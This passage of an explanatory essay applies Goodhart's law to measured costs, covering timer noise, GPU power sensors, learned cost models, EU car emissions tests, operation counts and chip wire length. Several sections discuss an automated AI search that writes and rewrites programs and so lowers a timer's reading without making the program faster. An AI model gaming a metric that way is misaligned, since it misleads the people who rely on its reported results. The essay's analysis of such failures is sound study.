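So far we have assumed that measurement errors affect good and bad versions alike. The programmer's erratic version, which relied on a busy network drive, is an exception.

Kwa and colleagues concede that independence between error and value seems to fail in practice, and they give an example where this matters. The value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get no error. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero, yet raising the threshold doesn't make the average value rise without limit, because nearly all the extreme readings come from the noisy, mediocre options. They give the limiting value as 0. It should be 1, because extreme readings within the noisy band still come mostly from the options with the highest values, but their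 point still holds.

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out two cases without independence. In the mild case, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. The average goal above a high threshold *m* becomes approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m.

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the real saving was 80% of the threshold when the error was independent of it. A covariance of 1 lowers this to 71%. A covariance of −1 raises it to 100%, because the errors then tend to understate larger savings, so an option must save more to pass. The outcome remains benign in their sense.

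The result depends on the assumption that the goal varies more than the error. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula puts the goal at −25% of the threshold, so harder selection makes the goal worse even though all the variables are normally distributed.

In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the average goal to its minimum, which they call strong Goodhart, whereas with independent heavy-tailed error it was only useless. A lighter tail makes this happen faster. If the error's tail falls like 1/x², doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter, and if it falls like 1/x⁴, to a sixteenth. This is because a lighter-tailed error in this construction produces extreme values only when the goal is very low, so an extreme reading is stronger evidence of a bad option.

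El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the average value of the goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. The cap on savings doesn't prevent this, because a new version can be slower by any amount even though it can't save more time than the old one takes.

These are constructions, and they establish only what could happen. Whether it does happen depends on how real timers and meters go wrong.

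### Timers mostly err on the slow side

A program under test shares its machine with other software. Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, modelled the interference as extra instructions scattered among the program's own. Extra instructions take time and never give any back, so

reading = undisturbed time + delays + timer error,

where the delays are never negative. In tests of programs written in the language Julia, they found heavy-tailed timings with many outliers. Even averages of 10,000 measurements didn't settle. For some programs the average jumped between two values from one trial to the next, and for others it drifted upwards.

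A heavy tail on the slow side is much less dangerous to a programmer looking for low readings. It may lead her to discard a good version, but it can't make a bad one look fast. It can still inflate the measured saving, which is the old program's reading minus the new one's. If a virus scan slows the old program's run by 40 ms, the new program appears to save 40 ms more than it does. If she times the old program only once, this error is the same for every candidate and doesn't change their order. If she times it again beside each candidate, the error varies between candidates, and she will pick the one for which the old program's run was slowed the most.

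Chen and Revels argue for taking the lowest of several timings instead of the mean or median. Since delays only add time, the lowest timing usually contains the least interference. In their tests it clustered around one value, even where the mean and median clustered around two. The comparison is fair only if every version is timed the same number of times, because more attempts tend to find a lower minimum. The lowest timing also estimates the undisturbed running time, which is shorter than what a customer with a busy computer will experience.

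Some timing errors also remain however many runs are averaged. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, points out that each run leaves the machine in a slightly different state for the next, through the contents of its fast memory or the temperature of its processor, which also depends on the temperature of the room. Averaging these effects away requires knowing how the state changes over time. Suppose the programmer times version A a hundred times on a cool morning and version B a hundred times on a hot afternoon. If the heat slows the processor, B will look slower relative to A than it really is.

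Melis gives up on absolute speeds and estimates the difference between programs within one experiment, so that any bias they share cancels. Alternating A and B would expose both to the same conditions. This requires the hidden state to affect both programs about equally, which is plausible for similar programs on one machine and much less so across machines. The difference is enough to choose the faster version, but not to tell a customer how many seconds the program takes.

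### Power sensors that look away

A program's energy use is its power added up over the whole run, so a meter that samples power at intervals can miss most of the run. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined the built-in power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and checked those in their own laboratory against an external meter. On two data-centre models, the A100 and H100, the readings covered only 25 milliseconds in every 100. A program lasting 325 milliseconds could appear to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts.

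This kind of error averages out, but simply repeating the program may not be enough. If a program's activity repeats every 100 ms, the sensor can measure the same quarter of it each time. On the A100, such a load produced errors with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting short pauses, so that the sensor measured different parts of the program, brought this below 5%. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating a program 32 times or for at least five seconds, with eight such pauses on GPUs that sample only part of the time. They also recommend running four separate trials with random delays between them, and they discard the start of each run, while the reading is still catching up. On nine realistic workloads, this reduced the average error from 39% for a single naive run to 5%.

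Very short programs are also hard to measure because some GPUs show average power over the previous second, so a reading taken during a brief run mostly reflects what the GPU was doing beforehand. If it was idle, the program appears to use less energy than it does, and the error favours whichever version finishes first. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external meter, notes that slow updates have forced researchers to run GPU programs for several orders of magnitude longer than normal. The longer run gives the sensor time to respond, but a chip that has been busy for many seconds is presumably hotter than one that has run a program once, so the researchers may be measuring under conditions that no user will meet.

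Many GPUs also keep a running total of energy, which seems like a better measure. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this total because one-second averages can't resolve short bursts of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats it as exact for its purpose, but *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that on the A100 and H100 it is subject to the same 25% sampling as the power readings. Yang and colleagues tested only the power readings, so their results don't settle the disagreement. Treating the total as exact seems rash until someone checks it against an external meter on the GPU model in question.

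### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The 5% error that remained after Yang and colleagues' corrections comes mainly from a small resistor on each card, whose true resistance differs slightly from its nominal value. Repeating a run on the same card therefore gives the same error. This hardly matters when comparing versions of a program on one card, because the reading rises and falls with true power, but it can matter a lot when comparing results from different cards. If one card reads 5% low and another 5% high, moving an unchanged program from the second to the first produces an apparent saving of about 9.5%. An error of this size can easily swamp a real saving of 3%, but not one of 50%.

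Comparing two versions of a program on the same processor removes a constant offset in the power reading only if both versions take equally long. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes a supercomputer, Portage, in which two of the four processors on each node share their power supply with network cards, which adds about 30 watts to their readings when the network is idle. This offset adds about 300 joules to a ten-second run but only 150 to a five-second run.

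Other errors depend on what the program does. Most Intel and AMD processors estimate their own energy use through RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) found that on one generation of AMD chips these figures came from a model rather than a measurement, and left out part of the energy used to read and write memory. On those chips, a version of a program that looks up stored answers instead of recalculating them would appear in every run to save more energy than it does.

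RAPL's counters reset to zero without any signal when they fill up, which takes about 60 seconds under heavy load, according to Intel's manual. Raffin and Trystram (2024), in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, found related bugs in many measurement tools, some still unfixed when they wrote.

Suppose an energy counter returns to zero every 10,000 joules, and a tool reads it only at the start and end of a run, adding 10,000 if the second figure is lower than the first. The tool correctly records 9,000 joules for a version that uses 9,000, but only 1,000 for a version that uses 11,000, because it misses a full turn of the counter. The worse version therefore appears nine times as efficient on every run. The error helps only versions that use a lot of energy, so it has the dangerous kind of dependence that Majka and El-Mhamdi studied. Reading the counter often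 enough fixes the problem, but a developer who tests the tool on a lightly loaded machine may never notice it.

Timing errors can be just as serious when they make a program look faster than it is, even if nobody tampers with the timer. Chen and Revels mention that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, sometimes delete the key part of a benchmark because nothing uses its result. The timer then accurately measures a program that no longer does most of its work. They add that seemingly irrelevant settings can change a program's speed by changing how its data lines up in memory.

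Nobody seems to have measured how often such faults occur across a large search, so how often real measurement error greatly exaggerates a saving is largely unknown. But even rare faults can swamp the real saving. In the worked example with normal noise, real savers made up 99.99% of the versions kept. Suppose one version in 10,000, whether or not it really saves time, has a fault that makes it appear to save at least 40 ms. Ordinary noise takes a version past that threshold only about once in 100 billion attempts, so practically every version kept is now a faulty one. Only 1% of them are real savers, the same share as before selection.

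Timing the winner again can expose a lucky reading, but not an error that recurs in every measurement. To catch that, the programmer has to measure differently, for example by using another timer or a meter at the wall socket. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* describes a partial version of this for GPU programs. The search ranks candidates by a deterministic estimate, which has no lucky readings but can have the same error every time for a given program. The developers then check the winners with metered energy.

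*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* adds an easier precaution. Its measurement software records which mechanism produced each energy figure and rejects zero as a measurement. Without that check, an energy counter that dropped to zero without reporting an error would have made the paper's main result look excellent.

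## Does the measure still fail at extreme values?

Most of the measurement errors described so far can affect an ordinary version of a program as easily as a very fast one. Extremal Goodhart matters only once optimisation reaches unusual versions. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two forms, model insufficiency and change of regime. Neither affects a directly measured cost, provided the instrument remains accurate at extreme values. But people often optimise a predicted cost, or one measured under test conditions, and then both forms apply.

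### A missing term and a change of regime

Model insufficiency occurs when a simplified model omits terms that matter only outside the ordinary range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of fitting a simple polynomial to data in which the higher-order terms have little visible effect.

Suppose the programmer's sorting program handles records in blocks, and she can set the block size, x, anywhere from 1 to 20 thousand records. Unknown to her, the running time in milliseconds is

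C(x) = 100 − 4x + 0.01x³.

She times sizes 1 to 5 and fits a straight line, roughly 99.5 − 3.7x, which matches all five timings to within 0.2 ms. The line slopes downwards, so its lowest prediction, about 26 ms, is for the largest block, 20. That block actually takes 100 ms, longer than any of the five she timed. The fastest whole-number size is 12, at 69.3 ms.

A closer fit wouldn't have helped, because a parabola fitted to the same five timings matches them to within 0.03 ms, and using it also leads to choosing size 20.

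In a change of regime, a learned relation holds over the range where it was learned but changes elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. In the first, a gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which changes the relation between measured wind speed and damage. In the second, the physical relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A formula that is right within that layer fails above it, even if the gauge is accurate.

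More data can, in principle, help with a missing term. Precise enough timings of small blocks would reveal the cubic term, although 1 ms of timing noise would make that hard. But no number of readings near the ground will show what the wind does higher up.

Neither form arises when the programmer measures running time directly, because she isn't relying on a learned relation that could be wrong. If she had timed size 20, she would have measured about 100 ms and rejected it. If a version does take 3 ms, that value is extreme, but it is still the actual running time.

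Direct measurement can go wrong, as the gauge shows. A programmer looking for low readings is most likely to reach the bottom of her instrument's range. If her timer ticks once per millisecond, it can't distinguish a program that takes 20 microseconds from one that takes 40. She can fix this by timing a thousand runs of each and dividing the total by a thousand. Errors at the top of the range matter less to her, since a gauge that records a gale as a strong wind still gives a high reading. An error there would mislead her only if it were large enough to make a high reading look low, as happened when the energy counter returned to zero.

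### How a search exploits a cost model

People predict costs because measuring them takes too long. *TLP* (2022) describes this problem for compilers that tune tensor programs, which do the array arithmetic in neural networks. A compiler may generate tens of thousands of versions of one program, and timing each version often takes hundreds of milliseconds. Many compilers therefore use a learned cost model to predict the running times, and run only the few dozen versions it predicts will be fastest.

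Developers train such a model on designs whose costs they know. They usually check it on other designs of the same kind, where it does well. A search then proposes new designs, some of them unlike anything in the training data, and ranks them by

prediction = true cost + model error.

A model can predict a low physical cost for a design because the cost is low or because the model underestimates it. Errors tend to be larger far from the training data, so many of the designs with the lowest predictions will be unusual.

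Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary designs that all take 100 ms and 10,000 unusual designs that all take 110 ms. The model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 ms for the ordinary designs and 10 ms for the unusual ones. If the errors are normal and independent, the lowest prediction will be about 96 ms among the ordinary designs and 71.5 ms among the unusual ones. The search therefore picks an unusual design that takes 110 ms because the model predicts it will take about 71.5 ms. Testing the model on additional ordinary designs would not have revealed the problem, because its predictions for those are nearly always within a few milliseconds of the truth.

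This is similar to the erratic versions that relied on a network drive, but the programmer could average out their noise by timing them again. Asking the model to repeat a prediction gives the same error. Many searches also adjust a design step by step in whichever direction lowers the prediction, so they don't have to find the model's mistakes by chance. If the model wrongly predicts that time keeps falling as blocks grow, the search will keep making the blocks larger.

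*Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021) deals with this problem in the design of accelerators, chips specialised for tasks such as running neural networks. The method uses a log of earlier designs and their performance, such as latency (the time a design takes to do its work), to train a model that predicts performance from a design's settings. An optimiser then searches for the settings with the best predicted performance. According to the paper, this can produce a design that has good predicted performance but performs poorly in the simulator.

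Its remedy is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. During training, the method looks for designs that the current model rates highly without support from the log, and trains the model to predict worse values for them. This makes the optimiser less likely to choose designs unlike those in the log, though it may miss good ones as a result. The model can't learn from this procedure alone which designs are impossible to build, so the method also trains it on logged designs known to be infeasible.

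*Goodhart Taxonomy* similarly recommends, as a general rule, choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies far outside the range where the proxy was learned. If the programmer had ruled out blocks more than twice as large as any she had timed, she would have used her straight line to pick size 10, which takes 70 ms, almost as good as the best available. But she'd have been lucky, because her five timings gave her no reason to set the limit at 10 rather than 20.

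In the accelerator work, the learned model is judged against a simulator, which is itself a model of the chip. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of methods that optimise from logged data, describes some vehicle-safety and rocket-injector test problems where the supposed true value comes from another learned model, fitted to simulation results. A method can do very well on such a problem without anyone measuring a physical object. Its score helps show whether the search exploited its own model, but reveals much less about whether it exploited the model used for scoring.

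### Measuring the winners and training again

The obvious remedy is to measure the sizes predicted to be fastest. When the programmer times size 20 and gets 100 ms, she learns that her line is badly wrong at large sizes. If she then fits a parabola to all six timings, it predicts that size 10 is fastest, at about 75 ms. The true time is 70 ms, so two extra measurements have brought her within 1 ms of the optimum.

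She needed both the new timing and a model flexible enough to fit it. When the parabola was fitted to only the first five timings, its lowest predicted time was at size 20. A straight line fitted to all six slopes upwards, so its lowest predicted time is at size 1, which actually takes 96 ms.

*Ansor* (2020), a system for tuning tensor programs, works in this way. It searches with a learned model, times promising programs on the real hardware, and trains the model again on the results. It also gives fast programs more weight in training. If y is a program's speed, scaled so that the fastest version scores 1, the training penalty is

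y · (predicted speed − y)².

The same error counts ten times as much for the fastest program as for one running at a tenth of its speed, so the model is most accurate for the kind of programs the search is likely to choose.

If the compiler chooses the program with the best measured time, an overrated program can waste a measurement but can't be chosen because of its rating. This largely removes the extremal failure, leaving only ordinary timing noise. Underrated programs are harder to recover. The compiler never runs a fast program that the model ranks near the bottom, so the mistake may go undetected. Timing a few programs chosen at random would catch some of these mistakes, but it would also mean timing many slow programs.

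Ansor typically measures fewer than 30,000 programs to tune one neural network. At 300 ms each, which is within *TLP*'s range, 30,000 measurements would take two and a half hours. That is reasonable for a network that will run for months, but the developers may have to repeat the measurements for every new type of machine. *TLP* reports that a model trained on one hardware platform does much worse on another.

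Much of the work on cost models is aimed at getting more out of each measurement. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020), about Google's own machine-learning chips, found that when access to the hardware was limited, a tuner with a learned model could find faster programs than one that relied on the hardware alone. The model generalised well to programs somewhat similar to its training set, but a search for unusual programs is liable to reach ones that are not. Further training on more data could improve the model. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict how a program changes under a whole sequence of compiler decisions, and reports that tuning then needs substantially fewer resources. Errors in such a model could presumably build up over a long sequence, so the programs the search selects would still need to be measured.

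Correcting predictions with real measurements works well for software, since any candidate can be run within a second or so. A chip designer can't build thousands of chips to correct a simulator, so they have to rely on its predictions for longer.

### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

A cost can also be measured carefully under conditions that differ from those of use. Fuel consumption is the best-documented case. European carmakers must meet targets for the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the cars they sell, and the official values come from a laboratory test. CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel burned, so the test in effect measures fuel consumption. One litre of petrol per 100 km corresponds to about 22.8 grams of CO2 per km.

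The official value can drift away from road consumption even when carmakers don't cheat with defeat devices (software that recognises a test and changes how the car runs). Suppose a carmaker can afford only one of two improvements. A more efficient engine would save 3 g/km both in the test and on the road. Switching the engine off when the car is stationary would save 5 g/km in a test with long stops, but only 2 g/km in typical driving. A carmaker judged on the test will pick the second. The test result is accurate and the saving is real, but after many such choices, cars will do better in the test than their road consumption would suggest.

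Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, traced the gap between road and official CO2 emissions over more than two decades for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Under the old European test, road emissions exceeded official values by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. The test reflected road emissions fairly well for 2001 cars but poorly for later ones, as one would expect from extremal Goodhart. But the trend alone doesn't establish that extremal Goodhart was the cause, because driving habits or traffic could also have changed over those fifteen years.

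Europe's switch to a new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), gives better evidence. The WLTP was designed to be closer to real driving and began replacing the old test in 2017. For cars registered in 2018, the average gap between test results and real driving was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. Both figures are for the same year's cars, so changes in driving habits can't explain the difference, and most of the 30% must have come from the old test.

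Since 2021, new cars have carried meters that record their lifetime fuel use and mileage. Díaz and colleagues used meter data from about 8 million cars and found an average gap of 18% for combustion cars (including ordinary hybrids) registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap is still growing, but much more slowly than under the old test.

The European Commission's earlier *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) put the 2021 gap higher, at 23.7% for petrol cars, 18.1% for diesels and 21.2% for the two together. Usable data covered only about 7% of that year's cars, and those were heavier than average, which may have biased the result. Díaz and colleagues had data for about 42% of that year's combustion cars and weighted them to match sales.

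Cars also have no single true fuel consumption in use. Weighting the Commission's cars by distance driven lowers the combined gap from 21.2% to 18.1%, because cars that covered more kilometres had smaller gaps. The weighted figure is better for estimating total fuel burned, and the unweighted one for telling a typical buyer how far to trust the official value. Drivers who log their fuel on the German website Spritmonitor.de report a gap of only 11–12%, possibly because most of them own their cars, and company cars usually have larger gaps. Consumption can also change without any change to the cars. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, estimates that lowering the daytime motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 km/h cut CO2 from petrol and diesel cars by about 3%.

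The Commission had expected a gap under the new test, because a laboratory can't reproduce everything that affects consumption on the road. Díaz and colleagues found that the average gap between 2021 and 2023 varied by make, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. If the gap were the same 19% for every car, buyers could add it themselves and the ranking of cars would still be right. But if a Renault with an official value of 120 g/km and a Toyota with 125 each had their make's average gap, they would emit about 151 and 136 g/km on the road, so the Renault would burn more fuel despite its better test result.

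Because the gap has widened, the official figures also exaggerate progress. According to Díaz and colleagues, the official average for new cars, excluding those with zero tailpipe emissions, fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while road emissions fell by 1%. The 1% is probably too low, because their 2018 estimate uses Spritmonitor reports and their 2023 estimate uses on-board meters, which give gaps 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the same registration years. If Spritmonitor understated the 2018 gap by as much, road emissions fell by about 6%, which is still less than half the official improvement.

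### Plug-in hybrids, where the test includes a prediction

The 16% also includes plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel. No laboratory can measure how often their owners will charge them, so the official value depends on a utility factor, the share of distance that the car is expected to cover mainly on its battery. If a car emits E grams per km with its engine running and nothing on its battery, a utility factor of u gives

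official value = (1 − u) · E.

With E = 150 g/km and a utility factor u of 80%, the official value is 30 g/km. If the owner drives only 20% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 120 g/km. Even if the laboratory measured E perfectly, the error in u makes the official value a quarter of the actual value.

Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids* reports similar percentages from an ICCT study of about 920,000 cars, with an assumed electric share of around 80% and an observed share near 20%. The table compares official and road emissions in g/km. Its 2024 figures come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of new European Environment Agency data by the campaign group T&E.

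| Year registered | Official | Road | Difference | Ratio | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 130 | 93 | 3.5 | Techno-Science |
| 2023 | 29 | 134 | 105 | 4.6 | Techno-Science |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 110 | 4.9 | T&E |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 121 | 6.0 | T&E |

The ratio makes the recent change look larger than it is. In T&E's figures, the difference in grams grew by 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the ratio rose by more than a fifth because the official value fell. The averaging method also affects the result. Díaz and colleagues calculate the gap for each car before averaging, which gives more weight to cars with very low official values. They report a gap of 401% for 2023, meaning that road emissions were about five times the official value. On any of these measures, though, official emissions have fallen while road emissions have risen.

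The utility factor is a small cost model based on a curve that gives cars with a longer electric range a higher expected electric share. Carmakers have moved along the curve to longer ranges, and fitting a bigger battery lowers the official value whether or not the owner plugs the car in more often. Techno-Science reports that the electric share in the ICCT data fell as range increased. The curve resembles the programmer's straight line, which predicted further savings from every increase in block size.

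The failure may also be partly causal. If past buyers of long-range cars charged them often because they were keen on electric driving, giving the same range to a less interested driver won't reproduce the habit. Either way, the electric share was the main influence on how much plug-in hybrids emit in use, according to *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a European Commission study of 7.7 million cars. For combustion cars, the study found that the main influences were mass and engine power.

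Regulators can measure cars on the road and correct the model, as compiler developers do with theirs. The on-board meters make this possible, but it takes years. The Commission published its first analysis of the 2021 cars in March 2024. A revised utility factor applied from 2025, and a second revision is due in 2027, though according to T&E the carmakers' association is pushing to cancel it. Díaz and colleagues recommend updating the curve regularly and tightening carmakers' future targets in proportion to any growth in the gap. Carmakers would then gain little from savings that appear only in the test.

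Battery-electric cars don't yet have to carry such meters, but Díaz and colleagues want to extend the requirement to them. TNO found that these cars' energy use on the road is rising, largely because they are getting heavier, while their official consumption is falling slightly.

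## Can the reading fall while the cost stays the same?

Fitting a bigger battery to a plug-in hybrid can lower its official emissions without lowering its emissions on the road. This is causal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it can happen even to people who understand the situation well. For example, a planner might use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but enough windmills there will slow the wind.

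A programmer who sincerely wants a faster program can accidentally lower her timer's reading without making the program faster, in much the same ways that someone would tamper with it deliberately.

### Three causal diagrams

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases. G is the goal, M is the proxy, X is a third quantity, and an arrow points from cause to effect.

| Case | Relation beforehand | Intervention |
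|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | M ← X → G | Someone sets X |
| Intermediary | G → X → M | Someone sets X |
| Metric manipulation | Any relation between G and M | Someone sets M |

Their example of a shared cause is a pair of tests on which students' marks correlate, partly because test-taking skill helps on both. If a teacher trains this skill, students may do better on both tests, but marks on one become a poorer guide to marks on the other. The programmer could make a similar mistake if she counted comparisons between records instead of timing her program. The sorting method affects both the count and the running time. Once every version uses the best method, the remaining differences in the count might come from how each version treats duplicate records, and those in running time from how it uses memory. Switching to the best method made her program faster, but reducing the count further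 might not.

For the intermediary case, suppose she judges running time by complaints from colleagues. When the program runs slowly, the sorted file arrives late and they complain. If she starts the job an hour earlier, the file arrives on time and the complaints stop, but the program still takes just as long to run.

Metric manipulation can happen even when she uses a timer. Say she moves half the sorting to a second processor core because two cores are often faster than one. Her timer stops when the first core finishes, so the reading falls from 100 ms to 50 ms. But the second core was busy with other work, so sorting the whole file still takes 100 ms.

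The shared-cause and intermediary failures depend on comparisons and complaints being different things from running time. If she times the program instead, and the timer works correctly, changing the sorting method can lower the reading only by lowering the running time. Meters do contain intermediaries, such as the voltage across the small resistor in a GPU's power sensor, but changing that voltage without changing the power is metric manipulation. For a directly measured cost, then, metric manipulation is the only form of causal Goodhart left. It survives because things other than the cost can also change the reading.

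In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant advises checking that a proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. A reading always fails this check, because changing the number on a timer does not make a program faster. The programmer instead has to check whether each change lowers the reading by lowering the cost.

### Choosing programs and writing them

None of this happens if the programmer only chooses among finished versions. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI, and that AI systems could easily avoid such errors where they arose. That was reasonable for a system that picks from a list, but one that writes a program, times it and rewrites it to lower the reading intervenes at every step.

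Suppose none of the programmer's two hundred versions stores its results. She then writes one that stores its last result, because some customers sort the same file twice. Her test sorts one file a hundred times. The first run takes 100 ms and the other 99 take 1 ms each, so the average reading is about 2 ms. A customer who sorts a new file each time still waits 100 ms. The earlier readings were a good guide to customers' waiting times only because none of those versions stored results.

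Changing the test set-up can have the same effect, for instance if she moves the sample file to a faster disk to make testing less tedious. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's benchmark for GPU programs, guards against some of these accidents by clearing the GPU's fast memory and supplying fresh copies of the data before every timed run.

Choosing from enough versions can also have the same effect as intervening. An automated search might generate two hundred million versions and keep only the one with the lowest reading. Some of those versions will probably do part of their work outside the timed period, and the search will choose one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this, noting that mistakes about causes can lead to regressional or extremal failures when people select instead of intervening. The programmer's real protection was her small pool of versions,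 written without reference to the test.

### Counting operations instead of timing them

Designers of neural networks often give a network's cost as a number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are mostly additions and multiplications. They can calculate it without running the network. A convolutional layer, common in networks that process images, slides a filter K pixels wide and K high over an image of W by H pixels. With C₁ channels of data coming in and C₂ going out, it needs

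2 · K² · C₁ · C₂ · W · H

operations.

In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) used a newer GPU to repeat experiments by Asperti and colleagues. In one, they widened the filter and shrank the image so that the number of operations stayed the same. The running time still generally rose, because a GPU can process many parts of an image at once but can't split up the work of a large filter as easily. With 150 channels, however, the time dropped suddenly from 0.69 to 0.44 ms once the filter was more than 19 pixels wide. Above that width, these layers ran faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half as many operations. Timing noise can't explain this, since the spread between repeated runs was at most a thousandth of the running time.

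In another experiment, layers ran 17–20% faster when their number of output channels was a multiple of four. Trimming such a layer from 128 output channels to 127 would cut its operations by less than 1% but probably make it slower.

Asperti and colleagues had proposed a formula to correct the count for the sizes of the filter and the image. On the newer GPU, its estimates were within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment but much too low in most of the others. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess how the original study had fitted the formula, which may explain some of the error. But the formula also leaves out the number of channels, which mattered a lot on their GPU.

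Comparisons of whole networks give similar results. *MobileOne* (2022) reports rank correlations with running time for networks designed to be efficient (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation). Operation count had a correlation of 0.47 on an iPhone 12 and 0.06 on a desktop processor. Parameter count, the number of values a network learns in training, had correlations of 0.30 and 0.07. Many designers of efficient networks try to keep these counts low, so optimisation may be partly responsible for the weak correlations.

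*Structural Pruning via Latency-Saliency Knapsack* (2022) reports that depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, need far fewer operations than ordinary ones but take almost as long on a GPU. The reverse also happens. According to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), removing batch normalisation (a step that rescales the data between layers) makes a network much faster but barely changes the operation count, so a designer who looked only at the count would have had no reason to try it.

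The operation count predicts running time better when the design stays the same and only the amount of work changes. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* found a linear relation between operations and time for multiplying large matrices, though for small matrices the time hardly depended on the count. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) tested two language models that rank search results, and running time rose with the number of operations for each. The count is unreliable for comparing the running times of different designs, though designers often use it that way.

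### Wire length on a chip

Timing a neural network layer takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason not to do it. Chip designers have more reason to avoid direct measurement. When they place the parts of a chip, they want low power, a small area and signals that arrive on time, but they learn these results only after several later design stages. *PPAPlace* (2026) reports an average wait of 3.7 hours per placement.

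Placement programs commonly minimise an estimate of wire length. They draw the smallest rectangle around each group of connected pins, take half its perimeter, and add up the results. A cruder version counts only the macros (large blocks such as memories), so a program can calculate it before placing the smaller parts.

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested six placement programs on 20 circuits, using OpenROAD, an open-source design tool, to run the remaining stages. In the table, OpenROAD's own placement scores 1 and lower values are better. "Lateness" is the total amount by which signals miss their deadlines.

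| Program | Estimated macro wire length | Final wire length | Power | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

Five of the programs had shorter macro wires than OpenROAD, but four of those five had more wire in the finished design. MaskPlace had by far the longest macro wires and the least lateness.

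The full estimate, which includes the smaller parts, tracked final wire length closely. But final wire length is not what designers ultimately want. On a circuit called ariane133, AutoDMP's final wires were 17% shorter than OpenROAD's, and its design used slightly less power and area, but its slowest signal missed the deadline by twice as much as OpenROAD's. Wang and colleagues explain that the stage that repairs late signals had added fewer buffers, which help signals arrive on time but take up space and power.

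Other studies found that wire length was a poor guide to the slowest signal. In *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), final wire length had a correlation of −0.65 with total slack (the margin by which signals meet their deadlines, negative when they are late) but only −0.10 with the worst slack. *PPAPlace* compared estimated wire length with the worst slack on ten circuits, and the rank correlation was never stronger than 0.21.

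*EGGPlacer* (2026) warns that pooling circuits of different sizes produces a high correlation between estimated and final wire length, because large circuits have long wires in both. This makes the estimate look more useful than it is to a designer, who works on one circuit at a time and so can't use size to rank placements. Among four variants of the paper's own placement method, macro wire length had a rank correlation of −0.47 with final wire length (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.21), so the variants with shorter macro wires tended to finish with longer wires. *EGGPlacer* cautions that this doesn't show that lengthening macro wires would shorten the final ones, or that other placement programs would give the same result.

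*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) examined 30 placements that already scored well on a proxy combining wire length, density and congestion. The proxy correlated poorly with the final results, and the paper concludes that it is not a sound target for optimisation. That may be right, but a weak correlation among these placements doesn't establish it alone, because Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that the correlation shrinks among the best-scoring options even where it still makes sense to pick the best scores. The comparison with OpenROAD is better evidence, because the programs with better proxy scores mostly produced worse designs.

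*See it to Place it* (2026) defends wire length on the grounds that it directly affects delay and power, whereas final results also depend on choices made after placement. These are good reasons to minimise wire length early, but they don't make it a measure of the finished chip. *EGGPlacer* reasonably recommends using the full estimate as a guide, since it takes little compute, and checking the final wires before claiming an improvement. Designers who care about timing would also need to check timing.

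### Speedups and their baselines

A figure can mislead even if it comes entirely from accurate measurements of running time. Programmers often report a speedup,

speedup = baseline time / new time,

which rises if the baseline takes longer, even though the new program is no faster. Suppose a new program takes 12 ms. If the old one takes 20 ms, the speedup is 1.67. If someone then finds a setting that lets the old program run in 10.6 ms, the speedup falls to 0.88.

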